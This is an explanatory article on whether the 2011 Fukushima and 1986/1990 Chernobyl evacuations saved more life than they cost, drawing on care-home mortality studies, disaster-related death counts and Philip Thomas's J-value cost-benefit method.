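*Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* followed patients who reached a hospital in Aizu, farther inland, in the second half of March. About 48% had died by the end of 2011, compared with 23% of a group of care-home residents. But the care-home residents had moved too, so the comparison can't show how many patients would have died if they had stayed.

Care home records provide better evidence. All eight homes in Minamisoma, a city north of the plant, were 20 to 30 km from it, where the government had told people to stay indoors. Within two weeks, every home had moved all its residents, partly from fear of radiation and partly because food, fuel and medicine were running out. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 715 people who had lived in five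 of these homes since 2006. Their annual death rate rose from 15 per 100 residents before the earthquake to 40 afterwards, or 2.7 times as high.

The homes fared very differently. In one, the death rate did not rise. It had its own medical service and moved its residents only once, in suitable vehicles and with government help. Another home had similar help, but its death rate rose almost fourfold, perhaps because its residents were already sicker. Three homes moved their residents about 300 km without government help. Their destinations were not ready for them, so residents slept on thin mattresses on the floor and went without medical supplies for three days.

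Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group that had not moved, so they could not separate the effect of moving from the shock of the earthquake. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) included one in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher...?* They compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two homes in the nearby city of Soma that did not evacuate. Over the next 90 days, after adjusting for age, sex and care needs, the residents who moved died at nearly three times the rate of those in Soma.

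They then estimated how many days of life the evacuation cost, and how many days radiation would have cost if everyone had stayed longer.

| Cause of the loss | Days of life lost by 191 residents | Days of life lost by 184 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving on 22 March, as they did | 11,000 | Not measured |
| Radiation from staying until 20 June | 1.7 | 26 |
| A dose of 20 mSv each | 100 | 1,000 |
| A dose of 100 mSv each | 530 | 5,300 |

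Leaving in March shortened the residents' lives by an average of 58 days each. At Soma's death rate, they would have lost only 880 days in total. By leaving three months earlier than they might have, residents and staff avoided losing a combined total of about 28 days to radiation, so the evacuation took roughly 400 times as much life as it saved.

That ratio applies to places with little fallout. The residents would have received only 0.4 mSv by staying until June, far less than people in the towns nearest the plant. The comparison with Soma may also overstate the harm done by the evacuation, because the Minamisoma homes were running out of supplies and some of their residents would probably have died if they had stayed. But even a dose of 100 mSv would have shortened the lives of residents and staff, in total, by about half as much as the evacuation did.

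The cancer risk from radiation would have fallen mainly on the staff, who were younger and had more years left to develop the disease. Residents can stay in a care home only if some staff agree to stay with them.

*Long-term observation of mortality among inpatients evacuated from psychiatric hospitals* followed 777 patients and found lower death rates among those moved farther. Distant hospitals may have been less crowded, or doctors may have sent fitter patients on the longer journeys.

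### Later deaths and illness

Japanese law counts a death as "disaster-related" when the physical strain of evacuation caused it by making an injury or illness worse. The family applies for certification, and a local committee decides. *Indirect Disaster‐Related Deaths Among Hemodialysis Patients* reports that Minamisoma's committee has certified 520 such deaths and that there are no uniform national criteria. Matsumoto and colleagues add that committees have certified some deaths without a medical evaluation, and that limits on who can apply may have kept others out of the count. *Considerations in relation to off-site emergency procedures and response for nuclear accidents* (Ashley, Vaughan and colleagues, 2017) cites a government total of 1,793 for the whole of Fukushima Prefecture by 2014. Nuclear power's death rate per unit of electricity is calculated from a later total of 2,313.

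More than 30% of the certified deaths in Minamisoma happened over six months after the earthquake, so the rushed evacuation of March 2011 cannot explain all of them. Long displacement probably contributed, because people who had moved repeatedly were among the most vulnerable. But in the later period, people who had needed little nursing care tended to die of cancer. Displacement might have made their cancer worse by interrupting treatment, but it would seldom have caused it.

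The evidence on chronic disease is mixed. Studies in the first three years found more diabetes, high cholesterol and high blood pressure among evacuees. *Comparative risk assessment of non-communicable diseases by evacuation scenario* (Nomura, Murakami and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,837 Minamisoma residents who had health checks in both 2010 and 2017. Diabetes rose from 2.8% to 8.1% among people who never left and from 3.5% to 11.7% among those still away in 2017. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups after adjusting for their health before the accident. High blood pressure became less common in every group. However, only a third of the people checked in 2010 were checked again in 2017, and the study could not include anyone who had died.

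The harm to mental health was clearer. In the prefecture's first survey of adult evacuees, about 15% reported severe psychological distress, compared with about 3% of the general Japanese population. The rate among evacuees roughly halved over the next few years. Many of them had also lived through the earthquake and tsunami, so relocation was not the only cause.

Chernobyl left similar problems. A 2005 report by several UN agencies and governments, quoted in WHO's *Chernobyl*, called mental health "the largest public health problem created by the accident". People thought their health was poor and expected to die early, partly because they had little accurate information. The same group of agencies reported that people who stayed in their villages, or went back, coped better than those the authorities had resettled. This suggests that resettlement made coping harder, but people who chose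 to go back may have been more resilient or more attached to their homes. The resettled families also lived through the collapse of the Soviet economy in unfamiliar towns, often without relatives nearby.

### How much radiation people avoided

In its latest assessment of Fukushima, UNSCEAR found no illness among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, and considered a detectable rise in cancer unlikely. Its dose estimates rely on reconstructions of where the plume went, where people were at the time and how well buildings shielded them. The estimates for evacuees cover the doses they received after leaving, which may be low because the evacuation worked, so analysts also have to estimate the doses people would have received if they had stayed.

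PolicyBristol's *Calculating the value of human life* (2018), a report by the risk researcher Philip Thomas, does this for Tomioka, a town of 16,000 people that it treats as the worst affected. Someone who stayed would have received 51 mSv in the first year and 20 mSv a year by 2017, or about 200 mSv over the six years. By the conventional estimate, 200 mSv adds 1 percentage point to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A fatal radiation cancer takes away between 9 and 22 years of life, according to PolicyBristol. At 20 years, the average loss is

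0.01 × 20 years = 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months. PolicyBristol's own answer is just under three months. The average Londoner loses four and a half months to air pollution, it adds, although that is hardly an argument for tolerating either. Doses received after 2017 would cost anyone who lived in Tomioka another two or three months.

In an interview that Shaw (2020) reprints in *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident*, Thomas says that staying would have shortened the evacuees' lives by an average of 19 days. The interview first appeared on the website of Generation Atomic, a group that campaigns for nuclear power. The average combines a few hundred people who would have lost many years each with everyone else, who would have lost nothing. It corresponds to between about 260 and 920 deaths from cancer, depending on whether it covers the 111,000 people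 ordered to leave or all 160,000 who left.

Thomas compares this with 1,121 deaths from exhaustion among evacuees in the first three years, which he says shortened evacuees' lives by an average of 37 days. That average implies that each person who died would otherwise have lived another 10 to 14 years, which seems high for a group that included many hospital patients and care-home residents. If they would have lived half that long, the average loss would be about 18 days, almost the same as the loss from staying. Using the later total of 2,313 deaths would roughly double that loss. The evidence therefore suggests that the evacuation took away at least about as much life as it saved, and perhaps considerably more.

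### How the J-value judges a relocation

Even a relocation that saves more life than it costs may be a poor use of money. Thomas developed the J-value (J for "judgement") to test whether a safety measure is worth its price. Thomas, in *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public*, defines it as

*J* = actual cost / the most it is reasonable to spend.

If *J* is above 1, the measure costs too much for the life it saves.

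The reasonable maximum comes from an index of the quality of life that rises with both income and the years a person can expect to live. In a simple form,

*Q* = *G*^*a* × *X*,

where *G* is yearly income, *X* is remaining life expectancy and *a* is a number below 1. Because *a* is below 1, each extra pound adds less to the index than the one before. A safety measure raises *X* but leaves people with less to spend. The most they should pay is the amount at which the two effects cancel out. For small changes, this is

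yearly payment = (*G*/*a*) × (gain in *X* / *X*).

Suppose someone earns £30,000 a year and can expect to live another 40 years, and that *a* is 0.15. Moving away would add three months to their life expectancy, or 0.625% of 40 years. The most they should pay to move is 0.625% / 0.15 = 4.2% of their income, or £1,250 a year, which comes to £50,000 over 40 years. If moving costs £200,000, *J* is £200,000 / £50,000 = 4, and the person should stay.

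Tomioka's residents gained roughly three months of life expectancy by leaving. Average incomes in Japan and Britain are similar, so £50,000 a head (about $75,000 in 2015) is a reasonable guide to what their relocation was worth. The costs outside the Fukushima plant were roughly $700,000 for each person still away after two years. Even if relocation accounted for only a fifth of that, *J* would be nearly 2. Doubling the assumed cancer risk, as the largest study of nuclear workers might justify, would lower *J* to about 1.

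The method reaches this answer despite using a higher value of life than official British appraisals do. PolicyBristol puts the J-value of an average British life at £8.6 million, compared with £1.83 million in the official appraisals. At the official value, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth only £18,300.

Thomas says that international data confirm the method, because the method predicts how life expectancy rises with national income. The predicted line explains 60% of the variation in life expectancy among 180 countries. This is weak support for using the method to decide who should leave home, because many theories predict that people in richer countries live longer, and the pattern cannot show how much a family would pay to avoid living on contaminated ground.

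### What the J-value studies found

In one of the ten papers listed in PreventionWeb's *Coping with a big nuclear accident (Closing papers from the NREFS project)* (2017), Waddington, Thomas and colleagues applied the method to both accidents. For Chernobyl, they found that relocation was worth its cost for people who would have lost about nine months or more of life expectancy by staying. The table combines results from PolicyBristol, Shaw's reprint and the University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*.

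| Relocation | People who left | Life they would have lost by staying | People the method would have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 116,000 | Over nine months for 31,000; three months on average for the other 85,000 | 31,000 to 72,000 |
| Chernobyl, from 1990 | 220,000 | 24 days on average; three months for the 900 at most risk | None |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 160,000, including 49,000 who left by choice | 19 days on average; just under three months in Tomioka | None |

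The higher figure for 1986 assumes that a whole community leaves if at least 5% of its residents would lose nine months of life expectancy. Overall, following the method would have meant moving about 9% to 21% of the people who left the Chernobyl area.

The second Chernobyl relocation is the clearest case against moving people. It came four years after the accident, so the authorities had had time to measure the contamination and plan. The average gain was only 24 days of life per person, but across 220,000 people that adds up to about 14,500 years, or roughly 660 to 1,600 cancer deaths avoided. The authorities therefore moved roughly 140 to 330 people for each death they prevented. That was a serious mistake if 40 relocations are as bad as one death, but worthwhile if it takes 800.

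The nine-month threshold also depends on how rich people are. The region around Chernobyl was poor and moving people was expensive, so under this method only a large gain in life expectancy could justify relocation. In the formula, halving people's income halves what it is reasonable to spend on them. If moving costs the same, they must face twice the risk before relocation is justified. Supporters can reply that a poor country has other urgent uses for the money, such as clinics and clean water, but that argument works only if the government would spend the savings on them.

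### When a cost model would move people

*Flexible Decision Making in the Wake of Large Scale Nuclear Emergencies* (Yumashev and Johnson, 2017) looks for the cheapest long-term response to an accident rather than judging a past relocation. Its model covers a single town, village or area of farmland for 15 years after an accident. At each moment the government can choose how many people live there, how fast to clean the land and, in farming areas, how much food to produce. The model finds the combination of choices with the lowest total cost, including the cost of illness caused by radiation.

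In the model, it is often best to leave people where they are, and often best to delay remediation. Short-lived caesium decays, so a government that waits has less contamination to remove. If people do have to leave, it can also be cheaper to bring them back once the dose has fallen. Waiting is less attractive if people are living on the land, because they keep receiving a dose. The best choice therefore depends on the initial radiation, the cost of each measure and the value placed on health.

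Yumashev and Johnson also want governments to draw zones around individual towns instead of using large circles, which matched the fallout poorly at Fukushima. Boundaries that follow the edges of towns would at least avoid dividing a community, though treating neighbouring districts differently may seem unfair.

The model does not show that the first evacuations were unnecessary. It leaves out the emergency itself, when nobody knows how much more material will escape, and assumes governments will probably evacuate as a precaution. It also leaves out public acceptance and long-term economic uncertainty.

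In a related study, researchers at the Open University simulated an accident at an imaginary reactor on the South Downs, in southern England. On average, only 620 people would have had to relocate permanently. The figure of up to a million for an American coastal site is compatible with this, because it came from the most severe accident modelled there, in bad weather, and included people who might later return.

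Staying indoors may be enough at first after a release at the 100 TBq limit. Shogo Takahara of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency calculated the dose people would receive over a week if they spent the first two days inside. Sheltering cut the dose from a release at the limit by about 40%, and even people who took no precautions were unlikely to receive 100 mSv. For a release like that from one of the Fukushima reactors, sheltering cut the dose by about 60%, but people within 30 km might still receive more than 100 mSv.

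### Objections to staying, and the replies

Officials had to act before they knew the doses. Murakami and colleagues say they are not criticising the care homes, because nobody knew in March 2011 whether the reactors would get worse. Some hospitals tried to follow the order to stay indoors but ran out of staff and supplies. Thomas does not blame the Japanese authorities either, since they had only Chernobyl to learn from. He is working with Indian authorities on a system that would use drones and local measurements to show residents their likely loss of life expectancy during an accident. Drone measurements could not have shown officials in 2011 what the three damaged reactors would release the next day.

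This objection does little to justify keeping people away for years. Residents of Naraha, a town of 7,700 people, would have received only 7 mSv in the first year, but the government did not reopen the town until 2015. The radiation alone would not have justified the delay, though tsunami damage and doubts about the plant's stability may have justified some of it.

Averages also understate the risk to some residents. According to Murakami and colleagues, a dose of 100 mSv shortens a 20-year-old woman's life by 49 days on average, but an 80-year-old woman's by only 1.4. A young family might therefore be right to leave a street where care home residents should stay. The dose can also vary greatly within a town. A garden with a reading of 19 microsieverts an hour in 2011 would have given its owner about 100 mSv a year by Japan's formula, twice Tomioka's average. The J-value study partly allows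 for such differences, because under its rule a whole community moves when 5% of residents face a large loss of life expectancy, but a community where 4% do would still stay.

Others object that residents should decide for themselves. Some 49,000 people left the Fukushima area without being ordered to, while more than 1,000 Chernobyl villagers returned home despite an evacuation order. The J-value is used to calculate what a person with average income and average attitudes to risk should want, but people in either group may reasonably want something else. A government could instead tell people their likely dose and pay for whichever choice they make. This would respect both groups, although a village might lose its school and its doctor if half the families left.

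Life expectancy also leaves out the loss of a community, and counting that loss would make relocation look worse. Thomas says his team counted only the direct cost of moving people and ignored the social disruption and the harm to their health, so a fuller calculation would have supported moving even fewer. The method also omits some harms of staying, such as cancers that people survive, constant worry about children playing outdoors, and crops that nobody will buy. These could matter a good deal in the worst places. In districts where staying would have shortened lives by an average of 24 days, the loss of home, work and neighbours was probably the greater harm.

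Three academics in history and communication, Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson, published a letter questioning the method and some of its assumptions. The J-value team answered in *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018), and Thomas believes the reply dealt with every point. According to the interview in Shaw, the letter was the only published rebuttal by 2020. That may be because the results are sound, or because few researchers outside the field had examined them closely.

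### Whether official guidance has changed

The principle behind these studies predates the J-value. Jensen (1992), in *Intervention Levels for Protective Measures in Nuclear Accidents*, describes ICRP advice that any protective measure should do more good than harm, including social harm. The ICRP also wanted small children, pregnant women and people in hospitals or other institutions to be considered separately. Jensen calculated that relocation in the Nordic countries would be worthwhile above about 10 mSv a month. If the dose stayed at that level, it would total 120 mSv in a year, six times Japan's limit.

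Under British guidance, officials already compare the dose a measure would avoid with the disruption it would cause. The guidance sets a lower level, below which they should not act because the disruption would probably do more harm than good, and an upper level, above which they should always act. According to Ashley and colleagues, the IAEA's 2015 guidance relies more on prescribed dose rates that trigger action. Under the ICRP's 2020 guidance on large nuclear accidents, governments should weigh the wider harm of evacuation and relocation, but its recommended levels are still in millisieverts and it does not adopt the J-value.

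Officials have listened to the J-value researchers more than they have acted on their advice. South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems* lists presentations to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and Britain's HSE, and says that a French radiation safety institute wants to extend the work. Thomas told his interviewer that HSE and Britain's nuclear regulator had resisted it. The British government said that responses to its 2017 consultation, including his, had helped shape its emergency rules, but its published reply did not address his warnings about mass relocation.

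Japan's rules specify the radiation readings at which people should evacuate or relocate, but Matsumoto and colleagues found no detailed standards for deciding whether to evacuate a hospital that is short of staff, medicine or power. They want each care home and hospital to have its own plan, agreed in advance with doctors and carers, and suggest using a computer simulation to compare the health risks of leaving and staying.
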